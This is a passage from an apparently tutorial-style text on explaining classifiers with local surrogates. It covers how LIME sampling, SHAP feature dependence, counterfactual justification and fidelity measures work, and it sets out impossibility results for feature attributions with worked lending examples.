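- **Numerical shuffle:** the reference records, with the values of age and working hours each shuffled between people.
- **Categorical shuffle:** the same, with the other four features shuffled instead.
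- **All-feature shuffle:** the same, with all six features shuffled.
- **Native LIME:** variants from LIME's own generator, which draws each feature separately from the overall data.

Burger measured disagreement as the mean squared difference between each surrogate's outputs and the forest's on the 50 most similar people in the held-out data. The changes in weights are relative to the joint reference.

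| Sampling | Held-out disagreement | Distance between weights | Top feature changed | Variants flagged as unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reference | 0.0064 | – | – | 4.2% |
| Joint redraw | 0.0064 | 0.019 | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| Numerical shuffle | 0.0064 | 0.052 | 16.4% | 4.4% |
| Categorical shuffle | 0.0066 | 0.048 | 17.6% | 4.8% |
| All-feature shuffle | 0.0066 | 0.060 | 20.4% | 4.8% |
| Native LIME | 0.0172 | 0.247 | 90.0% | 35.9% |

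Shuffling all the features changed the weights about three times as much as a simple redraw did, and in a fifth of cases it changed which feature ranked as most important. The held-out disagreement hardly differed, so it gave no reason to prefer one surrogate's ranking of features to another's. The shuffles were also mild, because they mixed values only among 150 people who already resembled one another.

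LIME's own generator is the exception. Its surrogates gave a different top feature for nine people in ten and disagreed with the forest 2.7 times as much. Burger cautions that this generator differs from the others in several ways, including how far its variants spread, so the experiment doesn't show which difference is responsible. Only 0.2% of its variants were physically impossible, partly because this experiment left out capital gains and losses.

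### Counterfactuals that rest on no data

A counterfactual is a single input, so one region where the model behaves oddly can be enough to make it misleading. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) looked for counterfactuals that exist only because of such quirks. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path, along which the model's output stays the same, connects it to a training example that the model correctly assigns to the same class. An unjustified counterfactual has no such path. For example, the model may output "approve" for an input that no such path connects to an approved applicant in its training data.

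To find the pockets, the researchers drew a ball around each test input, reaching as far as the nearest correctly classified training example of the other class. They filled the ball with random points, queried the model on them and linked neighbouring points that it assigned to the other class. If a group of linked points did not include a training example, they searched further out for a connection to one. If they found none, they counted the group as unjustified.

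Between 29% and 81% of test inputs had at least one unjustified pocket nearby, depending on the data and the model. The share was highest for a random forest trained on data about criminal reoffending, where on average 27% of the nearby points with the other label were unjustified. On a data set of Boston house prices, the share was 63% with a random forest and 29% with a support vector classifier, which draws smoother boundaries.

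Laugel and colleagues then ran three counterfactual methods on inputs where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. On the reoffending data, 94% to 98% of the counterfactuals the methods returned were justified. On a small data set about iris flowers, the figure was 63% for two of the methods. The pockets are therefore common, but existing methods often return counterfactuals outside them, perhaps because some accept a more distant counterfactual in exchange for a more confident prediction.

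An unjustified counterfactual is still true of the target model, because an applicant who submitted exactly that application would get the loan. But it is poor advice, because the application would have to fall within a small region of approvals that the lender never intended and that may disappear when the lender retrains the model. An analyst with only query access cannot test whether a counterfactual is justified, because the test requires the training data.

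### Features that depend on one another

A long dispute about SHAP involves the same tension between describing the model and describing the data. It concerns how to choose the values that stand in for hidden features. Drawing them from the data without regard to the revealed features breaks any dependence between the two groups and gives "interventional" SHAP values. Drawing them only from people who share the revealed values keeps the dependence and gives "conditional" or "observational" SHAP values. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the conditional way but calculated it in the interventional way, as an approximation.

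Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation was right and the definition wrong. In their example, a model has two yes/no inputs, and it returns x₁ and ignores x₂. In the data, x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and each equals 1 in half of the cases. The average output is therefore 0.5. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between the two features. If the analyst keeps the dependence between the inputs, as the definition does, revealing x₂ also reveals x₁, and each feature gets 0.25. If the analyst breaks the dependence, as the approximation does, x₁ gets the full 0.5 and x₂ gets 0.

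They argue that the numbers someone types into a program cause its output, whatever relationships hold among people's incomes, ages and addresses. To find the effect of one number, an analyst should set it and leave the others as they would have been. Typing a 1 into the x₂ field does not change x₁, even though observing that x₂ is 1 is evidence about x₁.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, defend keeping the dependence between features. Breaking it means splicing records together, and the results may be nothing like the data. They built an example with a known right answer. Normal records had 20 features that all clustered around the same value, either 0 or 1, while in outliers the first five features took the opposite value from the rest. A model learned to detect the outliers with 100% accuracy, and a correct explanation should give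 those five features the most credit. Interventional SHAP failed to do this for a quarter of outliers when the data had very little noise and for two-thirds when it had the most. Conditional SHAP made far fewer mistakes. Splicing caused these errors, because mixing features from two normal records often creates an outlier.

Frye and colleagues' other main argument is about hidden reliance on sensitive features. They trained a neural network on the census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then adjusted it with a penalty for depending on sex. The adjusted network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people. Its interventional SHAP value for sex dropped to zero, while its conditional value stayed about the same. The network could make nearly the same predictions without the field for sex because other fields carry much of the same information.

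A defender of breaking the dependence can answer that zero is correct, since changing the field for sex would no longer change the output. Frye and colleagues care whether the decisions are still correlated with sex, which they are. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) connects the disagreement to redlining, in which a lender refuses people by using a proxy for a characteristic it does not use openly. If our lender replaced the district field with the applicant's nearest branch, to the same effect, interventional values would give the district no credit and conditional values would give it some. The paper concludes that each option has a serious drawback. Conditional values require the analyst to model how all the features relate, and that model may be wrong. Interventional values require queries on unrealistic inputs.

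Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice should depend on the purpose, and they tested one case for each side. For loans, they trained a linear model on records from a lending website. They then reset up to ten of each applicant's features to their averages, in order of SHAP value. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional order. This is weak evidence, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is exactly the amount the output changes when that feature is reset to its average.

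In their other case, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response that depended only on those 40. They then trained a linear model that tends to use only one gene from each correlated group. Conditional SHAP values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional ones, because they spread credit across correlated genes, including genes the model did not use. When Chen and colleagues instead trained a model that spreads its weights across correlated genes, interventional values also recovered more of the 40. Training that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional values took six hours.

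As Sarpong and Commey point out, interventional and conditional Shapley values agree only when the features are independent. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) tries to combine the two approaches by splitting each value into a part due to the model and a part due to dependence between features. Interventional values, which break that dependence, suit someone who wants to know what a particular classifier does with each field. An auditor looking for discrimination also needs the conditional values, because an interventional value of zero for a sensitive field is no evidence that decisions ignore the characteristic.

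### Choices and warning signs

Published studies use very different settings, and readers need to know which ones. LIME generates 5,000 variants by default, whereas *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) used 200, with a kernel width of 0.1. If the weights fall off as they do in LIME, a variant at a distance of 0.5 would get less than four millionths of the full weight at that width. Unless the changes were very small, only a few of the 200 variants would have much effect on the surrogate.

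An explanation can change from one run to the next when too few of its variants are useful. In the step model with s = 0.25, only about one variant in 31,600 lands above zero, so 85% of runs with 5,000 variants have none above the threshold and return a slope of exactly zero. When one variant does cross, the slope is about 0.003, six times its long-run average. Agarwal and colleagues proved an upper bound on the number of variants needed for a given precision, and once the width is small, halving it multiplies that bound by 64. In their own experiments, far fewer variants were enough and narrower neighbourhoods settled faster, so an analyst can better judge how many are needed by repeating the explanation with a new random seed than by using the bound. *ABLE* (2025) includes this kind of repetition in its definition of a stable explanation, and Garreau and von Luxburg usually report 100 runs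 instead of one.

Agreement between runs with different seeds shows only that the analyst has drawn enough variants. With 5,000 variants, nearly all runs of the step model give a slope between 0.23 and 0.25 when s = 1, and between 0.094 and 0.099 when s = 4. Rerunning the analysis at either width would give stable results without revealing that the other width gives a very different slope. To detect this kind of dependence, the analyst has to change the settings as well as the seed.

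| Choice | What can go wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Number of variants | Too few | Weights change with the random seed, and the spread shrinks as variants are added |
| Width | Too narrow | Almost all variants get the same output |
| Width | Too wide | Very different inputs get nearly the same weights |
| Bins | An edge or a central bin distorts the weight | Weights jump after a tiny change to the input, or vanish with one more bin |
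| Source of variants | Impossible or rare records | Variants break known limits, or a simple classifier can tell them from real records |
| Dependent features | Credit goes to the wrong question | Interventional and conditional values differ |
| Counterfactual search | The result lies in an isolated pocket | The label flips back after a small further change, and no real record of that class is nearby |

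Sampling whole records from similar people avoids impossible variants, but it requires realistic records, which query access to the model does not provide. Also, if two features always move together in those records, the surrogate cannot separate their effects, so their weights may swap between runs while the surrogate's outputs stay the same. In that case, the analyst can query the model on a few unrealistic records that change one feature and hold the other fixed, and report those results separately.

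## Choosing the surrogate's form and measuring its fidelity

After collecting the target model's outputs, the analyst must still decide how complicated the surrogate may be and how to measure its agreement with the target model.

### Simplicity, fidelity and coverage

A surrogate that tests only whether income minus debt is over 20,000 matches 99% of the lender's decisions. Adding a test for whether the applicant lives in the district raises this to 100%. An analyst who wants to keep a single test can also reach 100% by limiting the explanation to decisions about applicants who live outside the district.

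Poyiadzi and colleagues use "coverage" to mean the size of the region that a surrogate describes. They suggest fixing one or two of coverage, fidelity and complexity, and studying the rest. For example, an analyst might fix the region and the number of features and look for the best fidelity, or require a certain fidelity and see how much more complex the surrogate must become as its coverage grows.

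In one experiment by Poyiadzi and colleagues, the target model was a neural network that separates two interlocking crescents of points. They drew 2,000 points from a circle around one input, fitted a simple two-feature formula as the surrogate, and repeated this with smaller circles. Fidelity rose as the circle shrank. One feature's coefficient was positive in the largest circle but became negative in smaller ones and eventually stabilized there. Someone who saw only the widest surrogate would get the direction of that feature's local effect wrong. The researchers therefore recommend fitting surrogates over a range of sizes instead of looking for one correct size. They also refitted the surrogate 500 times at each size, using fresh samples of 200 points, to distinguish real changes in the coefficients from sampling noise.

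### When a simple approximation exists

A global surrogate has to approximate the classifier on every input, and for some classifiers no small tree can do that well. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, studied when a good small tree exists. Their surrogates are decision trees built from a fixed set of simple yes/no questions, and a tree's depth is the maximum number of questions used to classify any input.

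They call the classifier approximable if, for every distribution of inputs and every error rate ε > 0, some finite tree disagrees with it on at most a fraction ε of inputs. They call it interpretable if a single formula, the same for all distributions, gives a tree depth that achieves this for any sufficiently small ε.

One might expect a whole range of cases, with the necessary depth growing slowly for some classifiers and quickly for others. Bressan and colleagues proved that there are only three, as long as the stock of questions has a finite VC dimension, a standard limit on how many patterns the questions can pick out:

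1. For some distributions, no tree gets the error below a certain level.
2. Trees can reach any accuracy on any distribution, but no formula bounds their depth.
3. One fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every accuracy.

They illustrate this with a classifier that outputs "yes" inside a circle and "no" outside it. If trees can only cut the plane along vertical lines, no tree can separate two points that lie one above the other, so the circle belongs to the first case. If the cuts can run in any direction, the circle belongs to the second case, because the tree needs more and more cuts as the inputs get closer to the edge. But if no inputs fall within a thin ring around the edge, a polygon can be drawn inside the ring, and a fixed number of cuts along the polygon's sides is enough.

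The lender's income rule can fall into the second or the third case, depending on which questions the tree can use. A tree that can test income minus debt needs only one question. A tree that can test only income alone or debt alone can do little better than chance. For example, 1,000 applicants from outside the district could be lined up so that debt rises by 10 from each one to the next, and income exceeds debt by 20,001 and 19,999 in turn. The lender approves every second applicant. Because income and debt both rise along the line, each question can only cut the line at one point, so a tree of depth 5 divides it into at most 32 stretches. Within each stretch, the numbers of approvals and refusals differ by at most one, so the tree gets at most 516 of the 1,000 decisions right. A deeper tree is also limited to about half the decisions if the line is long enough.

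Real applicants are not distributed like this, and a shallow tree may match the classifier well on them. But the example shows that the features an analyst gives the surrogate can matter as much as the number of questions.

The proof of the three-way result starts from the weak requirement that, for every distribution, some tree of depth d beats guessing by at least a margin γ. If this holds, a theorem from game theory gives a mixture of such trees in which a clear majority is right on each input. A limited number of trees drawn from the mixture still has the right majority, and stacking them under one another gives a single tree of fixed depth. If no depth meets the weak requirement, a mixture of harder and harder distributions gives a counterexample to any proposed formula for the depth.

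A tree of fixed depth can still be too deep to read. For sets of questions without a finite VC dimension, the paper's bound on the depth is (d/2γ²) × log(1/2ε). With d = 3, γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, it allows a depth of several hundred questions. Bressan and colleagues also prove only that such a tree exists, leaving open how to find it and how many queries that would take.

### Four measures of fidelity

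An analyst can measure fidelity in several ways on a set of n inputs drawn from the evaluation distribution:

- The share of matching labels is the number of inputs to which f and g give the same class, divided by n.
- The mean squared score difference is D(g) = (1/n) Σ (g(x) − f(x))².
- R squared is R² = 1 − D(g)/V, where V is the variance of the target model's scores on the same inputs.
- Target-Model Skill, which Burger introduced, is 1 − D(g)/D(r), where r is a reference predictor that the analyst names.

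R² and skill both equal 1 when the surrogate reproduces the scores exactly and fall below 0 when it does worse than the reference. R² is the skill measured against a reference that gives every input the target model's average score.

The measures can disagree. Suppose a lender's model approves applicants with a score of at least 0.5.

| Applicant | Target score | Surrogate score | Same decision? |
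|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | Yes |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | Yes |
| C | 0.45 | 0.55 | No |
| D | 0.05 | 0.10 | Yes |

The squared differences add up to 0.025, so D is 0.00625. The target scores average 0.5 and have a variance of 0.09375, so R² is 0.93. Yet the surrogate gives one applicant in four the wrong decision. Conversely, a surrogate that scores every approved applicant at 0.51 and every refused one at 0.49 matches all the labels but does not show who was nearly refused.

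When the scores are probabilities, the squared difference between them is how much larger the surrogate's expected squared error would be than the target model's if the target model's probability were true. Suppose the target model gives a 0.7 probability of repayment and the surrogate gives 0.5. If 0.7 were the true probability, the expected squared error would be 0.21 for the target model and 0.25 for the surrogate, and the gap of 0.04 is the squared difference between the two scores. Burger points out that this equality holds in general, and that the interpretation treats the target model as the standard without showing that the target model is right.

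### What richer local surrogates gain

The recent paper *Beyond Linear Surrogates* tries to raise fidelity by replacing LIME's linear formula with a spline, a more flexible formula whose slope can change at certain points. It also draws variants directly from a ball around the input instead of using LIME's distance weights. LEMON, an earlier method, samples from the ball too but fits a linear formula, so comparing the three methods separates the effects of the two changes. Across five data sets, three types of target model and six widths, LEMON reduced the square root of D by an average of 47% compared with LIME. The spline reduced it by 32% compared with LEMON, or about 65% compared with LIME.

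Much of the improvement over LIME therefore came from the sampling. The comparison also favours the newer methods, because the test inputs came from the same kind of ball as their fitting inputs. The spline did not always have the lowest error. For a neural network trained on breast cancer data, at LIME's default width, the spline's error was 0.287 and LEMON's was 0.228.

In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) replaced the linear formula with a decision tree converted into a small neural network. Each question in the tree gets a graded answer instead of a yes or no, and further training adjusts all the questions together. The target models were neural networks. The table shows three of the eight data sets. Two of these concern house prices, so their target models predict an amount instead of a class. Stability is the average similarity between explanations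 from repeated runs, and a value of 1 means that the weights always have the same proportions.

| Data set | R², linear | R², ordinary tree | R², neural tree | Stability, linear | Stability, neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Ames house prices | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

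The neural tree had the highest R² on seven of the eight data sets. On the other, Ames, the linear formula had a higher R² than both trees, so a more flexible form does not guarantee a closer fit. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that the neural tree's lower stability reflects its greater expressive power and does not make it inferior. But because of that lower stability, someone who receives a single explanation might have received a noticeably different one from another run.

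A spline surrogate is more faithful than a linear one but harder to read. A linear surrogate gives one number per feature. In a spline, income might add 0.02 per thousand up to 45,000 and nothing above that, and some terms may combine two features. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* condenses these terms back into one number per feature, which loses the detail that made the spline accurate. Simply adding the coefficients can cancel a real effect. For example, a spline can represent a steady rise of 0.02 per unit as +0.02 for each unit above the turning point and −0.02 for each unit below it, and these coefficients sum to zero.

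In a neural tree, a reader cannot simply follow one path from top to bottom, because graded answers let several branches contribute to the same output. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos say that users can still trace a path and extract rules. They measure quality by fidelity, stability and smoothness between neighbouring inputs, none of which involves a human reader.

### How precise the estimate is

An analyst should measure fidelity on inputs that were not used to fit the surrogate. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (2020) warns that surrogates fitted on a shared, finite data set can overfit it, and so match the target model better on that data than on other inputs. An analyst who can query the target model and has a source of new inputs can easily get fresh test cases, because the model supplies the labels.

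Suppose a surrogate matches 950 of 1,000 fresh inputs. The estimated fidelity p is 95%, and the usual 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.95 ± 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05/1,000) = 0.95 ± 0.0135,

or 95% plus or minus about 1.4 percentage points. Matching 95 of 100 would leave a margin of 4.3 points, and halving any margin takes four times as many inputs. The number of surrogates the analyst considered earlier does not matter here, because the analyst settled on one before drawing the test inputs. It would matter if the analyst tried several on the same test inputs and reported the best.

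The formula is unreliable when agreement is near 100%. If the surrogate matches the classifier on all 1,000 inputs, the formula gives a margin of zero. But a surrogate that disagrees on 0.3% of inputs would still match on all 1,000 about 5% of the time, so the analyst can say with 95% confidence only that disagreement is below about 0.3%.

The interval around the fidelity estimate accounts only for sampling error. If the inputs came from the wrong distribution, using more of them will make the estimate more precise, but it will still measure fidelity on the wrong distribution.

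### What an average hides

When a classifier predicts one class most of the time, a surrogate can achieve high fidelity by always predicting that class. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a random forest on US census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. In the test data, 23.6% of people did. The forest correctly identified 59.3% of them, and 77.4% of its positive predictions were correct, so it predicted earnings above $50,000 for about 18% of people. A surrogate that never made that prediction would match the forest on the other 82% or so without using any feature.

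Poyiadzi and colleagues guard against this by reporting agreement separately for inputs that the target model labels "yes" and those it labels "no". The constant surrogate would score 0% on the "yes" inputs and 100% on the "no" inputs. Comparing the surrogate with a reference predictor that always outputs "no" also exposes the problem, since the constant surrogate does no better.

Separate figures for the two classes do not fully solve a similar problem in the district where the lender refuses everyone. A random sample of 1,000 applicants includes only about 20 from the district, where the income surrogate matches half of the decisions. With 10 matches among 20, the margin of error is 22 points. An analyst who cares about the district should therefore sample it separately. With 1,000 applicants from the district, the margin falls to about 3 points. R² is undefined there because its formula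 divides by the variance of the decisions, which is zero when every applicant is refused.

An average over a neighbourhood can also hide poor agreement near the input being explained. Burger tested this with a neural network that separates two noisy crescents of points. The 50 inputs explained were close to the network's decision boundary, where its probability was between 0.49 and 0.51. For each one, Burger fitted a logistic surrogate to 3,000 normally distributed variants and tested it on 4,500 new ones. Skill was measured against a reference predictor that always gave the network's average probability on the fitting variants.

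| Distance from the explained input | Share of test variants | Mean squared difference | Target-Model Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 and above | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| Whole neighbourhood | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

Near the explained inputs, the squared difference was twice the overall figure, and the skill there was about a third of the overall skill. The overall figure looks good because nearly four-fifths of the variants are far from those inputs, where the surrogate does better. At the explained inputs, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average. Fitting the surrogate to the network's probabilities instead of its labels made almost no difference.

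Burger chose inputs near the boundary, so the gap may be smaller for inputs that the network classifies confidently. With more features, however, the weighting can become much more uneven. In two dimensions, 4.4% of normally distributed variants with a standard deviation of 1 should fall within 0.3 of the centre. In ten dimensions, fewer than two in a billion should. An ordinary test sample would then contain no variants that close, so the analyst would have to generate some specially.

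### Equally faithful surrogates with different reasons

Even a surrogate with high fidelity everywhere in the data may give the wrong reasons. Suppose the loan form asks for both annual income and last month's pay, and annual income is almost always 12 times last month's pay. One surrogate uses annual income and another uses 12 times last month's pay. If they give different decisions for only 0.1% of applicants, their fidelities can differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, whichever field the lender's program uses.

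With linear surrogates, the coefficients can vary even more. On records where x₁ equals x₂, the formulas x₁, x₂ and 3x₁ − 2x₂ all give the same output. Yet the first gives x₂ no weight, the second gives it a positive weight, and the third counts it against the applicant. Fidelity measured on those records can't distinguish the formulas, so the analyst has to query records where x₁ and x₂ differ.

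Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, found that similarly faithful surrogates can also give different predictions for the same person. They used only queries to copy neural networks trained on census data, then generated thousands of slight variations of each copy. For between 20% and 100% of people, depending on the data and settings, at least one variation gave a different prediction from the copy. A person counted towards this figure even if only one variation among the thousands differed, and any single variation usually differed from the copy on far fewer people.

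Fidelity can also stay nearly the same when an explanation changes. Patel kept the random forest fixed but replaced each person's exact age with the middle value of an age band before giving it to the forest. The R² of LIME's surrogates stayed nearly constant while the weight on age changed. In four of the six versions, though, the weight changed no more than it did when Patel reran LIME on the original ages.

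Different explanation methods disagree even more than variations of one method. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The data scientists expected the methods to give the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs, but not the same numbers.

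Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods. LIME and the query-based form of SHAP need only the model's outputs, while the other four use gradients and so normally need access to the model's internals. On records of criminal defendants with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants, meaning that features one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other. For news articles, the researchers compared each method's top 11 words and found that, in most pairs, fewer than 10% of these words appeared in the same position in both lists.

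Results for images were more mixed. LIME and SHAP, which both scored whole patches of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Two gradient methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

Some disagreement is unavoidable, even between correct calculations, because the methods measure different things. Take a score of 2x₁ + x₂ and an input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5. The gradient is 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so x₁ ranks first. Another of the six methods multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, which gives 2 and 5, so x₂ ranks first. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a range of attribution methods as linear surrogates that differ in their neighbourhood and in how they measure error. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves that no such method can be best in all neighbourhoods, so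 asking which explanation is best makes sense only for a specified neighbourhood.

People who use these methods rarely settle disagreements that way. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

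### Matching the model but missing what made it better

People often choose a neural network because it predicts better than a simple formula. A surrogate can match most of the network's output and still lose that advantage. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) studies this with a linearity score, λ(f), the R² between a network's outputs and those of the best linear surrogate. The networks in the study predicted amounts instead of classes, but the same calculation works for a classifier's scores.

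On data about medical insurance costs, the surrogate reproduced 92% of the variance in the network's predictions (λ = 0.92), but it predicted the actual costs less well than a linear model trained directly on them. Measured against the actual costs, R² was 0.87 for the network, 0.78 for the linear model, and 0.67 for the surrogate.

This gap probably comes more from the particular network and fit than from linear surrogates in general. If the network gave the exact average cost for each combination of features, the best linear formula for the network would also be the best one for the costs, and the two linear models would do equally well. Even that ideal surrogate would lose everything the network gained by not being linear, so the general warning still holds.

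A second experiment used California house prices. Eshbaugh trained the network on areas in the middle 80% of the income range, then also tested it on the richest and poorest areas. Fidelity (λ) was about 0.65 in both the middle and the richest areas, even though the surrogate's typical error was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle areas and 0.086 smaller in the richest. In the poorest areas, λ fell to 0.289.

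### Consistency and sufficiency

The measures so far compare the outputs of two models, but many explanations do not come with a second model. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) proposes two measures that need only the explanations and the predictions. Let e(x) be the explanation for input x, and let x′ be another input drawn from the same distribution.

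- Consistency is the probability that x′ gets the same label as x, given that it gets the same explanation.
- Sufficiency is the probability that x′ gets the same label as x, given that the explanation of x is true of x′, whatever explanation x′ itself gets.

The lender's model illustrates the difference between consistency and sufficiency. Suppose half of the applicants outside the district also pass the income test. The lender tells approved applicants, "Your income exceeds your debt by more than 20,000." It tells refused applicants from the district that they live in the wrong place, and everyone else that they failed the income test. Consistency is 100%, because everyone who is given the first explanation got the loan. But that explanation is also true of the 1% of applicants who pass the test but were refused because they live in the district. In total it is true of 50% of applicants,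 and 49 in every 50 of them got the loan, so its sufficiency is 98%. At a branch where half of the applicants came from the district, its sufficiency would be 50%.

For an anchor, sufficiency equals the rule's precision. For a decision-tree surrogate, which explains each input with the rule for its branch, consistency and sufficiency are equal. SHAP is perfectly consistent because its numbers and a fixed constant add up to the model's output, so two inputs with the same numbers have the same output. LIME does not guarantee consistency. Sufficiency is hard to define for either method, since a list of weights does not specify which other inputs it applies to.

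Both measures can also be estimated only when different inputs share an explanation. Dasgupta and colleagues trained a linear model to classify film reviews and tested methods that highlight words. An explainer that picked the word with the largest coefficient had a consistency of 0.69 and a sufficiency of 0.71. Anchors, which relied on queries, scored 0.54 and 0.61, and always highlighting the first word scored 0.37 and 0.48. Highlighting the whole review is perfectly consistent and sufficient by definition, but its estimated scores were zero because no two reviews were the same.

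A different estimator would not solve this problem. Dasgupta and colleagues proved that when every explanation is different, a perfectly faithful explainer and one that scores only 0.5 can look identical on any finite sample. One remedy is to group similar explanations. Rounding SHAP values to one decimal place on the census data raised the estimated consistency from 0.02 to 0.95. But the result depends on how the explanations are grouped. On a data set of chess positions, the same rounding left the estimate at zero, while keeping only the signs raised it to 0.33.

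### What a fidelity report should state

Burger recommends deciding first which inputs an explanation is meant to cover, then testing the surrogate on new inputs both across that region and close to the explained one. Burger also advises against combining fidelity, the realism of the variants and the stability of the weights into a single score, because their relative importance depends on the application. A useful report of fidelity would state:

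- where the test inputs came from, how many there were, and that none of them served to fit or choose the surrogate
- the measure, its margin of error, and the result for a simple reference predictor on the same inputs
- separate results for each class, for any group that matters to the decision, and for inputs close to the explained one
- the size of the surrogate and the features it could use
- whether other surrogates with about the same fidelity give different top features or signs.

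For the lender, such a report might show that the income rule matched the lender's decisions on 990 of 1,000 new applications, or 99% plus or minus 0.6 points, while refusing everyone would have matched 510. On a separate sample of 1,000 applications from the refused district, the rule matched 500, or 50% plus or minus 3 points. In all 500 errors, the rule would approve an applicant whom the lender refused. Adding a second question to the rule, about the district, would remove them all.

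## Using feature attributions to predict the effect of changing an input

In the United States, lenders must give rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) reports that lenders typically look for these reasons with methods such as SHAP and LIME, and list the top-scoring features in a letter. An applicant who learns that income counted against them will probably conclude that a higher income would help.

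The applicant's conclusion can be wrong even when the attributions are exact. Suppose the applicant lives in the district the lender refuses and has an income of 30 and a debt of 20. The baseline is an approved applicant from another district with an income of 60 and the same debt. Either the lower income or the district is enough for a refusal, so whichever SHAP switches first from the baseline's value to the applicant's gets −1, and on average each gets −0.5. The applicant reads that income counted against them, finds a job that pays 60 and reapplies. The lender refuses them again because it refuses applicants from that district at any income.

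### A choice between two behaviours

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large family of attributions cannot support this kind of inference in general. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the target model's output for the explained input, minus its average output over the baseline.
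- **Linearity:** if one model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks, moves in a straight line from a baseline input to the explained one and uses the gradients along the way to calculate each feature's share of the change in output. The theorem does not apply to plain gradients or LIME weights, because they do not have to add up to any particular total.

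In the theorem, an analyst uses attributions to choose between two descriptions of the target model near one input. For example, A could be that a slightly higher income raises the applicant's score, and B that it lowers the score. The analyst sees the attributions for all the features and answers "A" or "B" by any rule, including a randomized one. The rule's sensitivity is the lowest probability of answering "A" among all models in the model class for which A is true. Its specificity is the lowest probability of answering "B" among those for which B is true.

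A perfect rule has a sensitivity and a specificity of 1, for a total of 2. An analyst who ignores the attributions and answers "A" with probability q has sensitivity q and specificity 1 − q, for a total of 1. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no rule based on complete and linear attributions can exceed a total of 1, under two assumptions. The baseline must include some values of each feature outside the neighbourhood the question is about, and the model class must include models that behave the same way inside the neighbourhood but differently outside it. Neural networks easily meet the second assumption.

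### Why one attribution fits opposite behaviours

The proof changes the model far from the explained input, where the change affects the attribution but not the answer to the analyst's question.

1. Take one model for which A is true and another for which B is true. Their attributions may differ.
2. For one feature, say income, choose an extra term that is zero for all incomes near the applicant's and positive for some incomes in the baseline. Let m be its average over the baseline.
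3. Add c times this term to the first model. Its behaviour near the applicant stays the same, so A is still true.
4. Work out the new attribution. The extra term is zero at the applicant's income and averages cm over the baseline, so completeness gives it a total attribution of 0 − cm. The term uses only income, so the whole amount goes to income. By linearity, the income attribution changes by −cm.
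5. Choose c to make the income attribution any number at all, and do the same for every other feature.

Two models can therefore have identical attributions for every feature even though A is true for one and B is true for the other. Any rule based on these attributions gives the answer "A" with the same probability q for both models. Its sensitivity is at most q and its specificity is at most 1 − q, so their sum is at most 1.

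The theorem already assumes exact attributions, so more computing power does not help. Interpreting the attributions more cleverly does not help either, because the two lists are the same.

### A curve with one feature

A feature can have a negative attribution even when increasing it would raise the output. Suppose a target model has one feature and the output f(x) = 2x² − x, and we want to explain the output at x = 1. The slope there is 4x − 1 = 3, so a small increase in x raises the output. If the baseline is spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5, x has a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75, so the average output over the baseline is 2 × 0.75 − 0 = 1.5. The output at x = 1 is 1. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the difference between these two outputs, so x, the only feature, gets an attribution of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

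We can now follow the proof and alter the model only for values of x below −0.5, by adding a constant c to its output there. A third of the baseline lies in that range, so the average output rises by c/3 and the attribution at x = 1 becomes −0.5 − c/3. With c = −4.5 it is +1, and with c = 4.5 it is −2. The slope at x = 1 is 3 in every case. (A steep ramp instead of a sudden jump would make the altered model continuous and have almost the same effect.)

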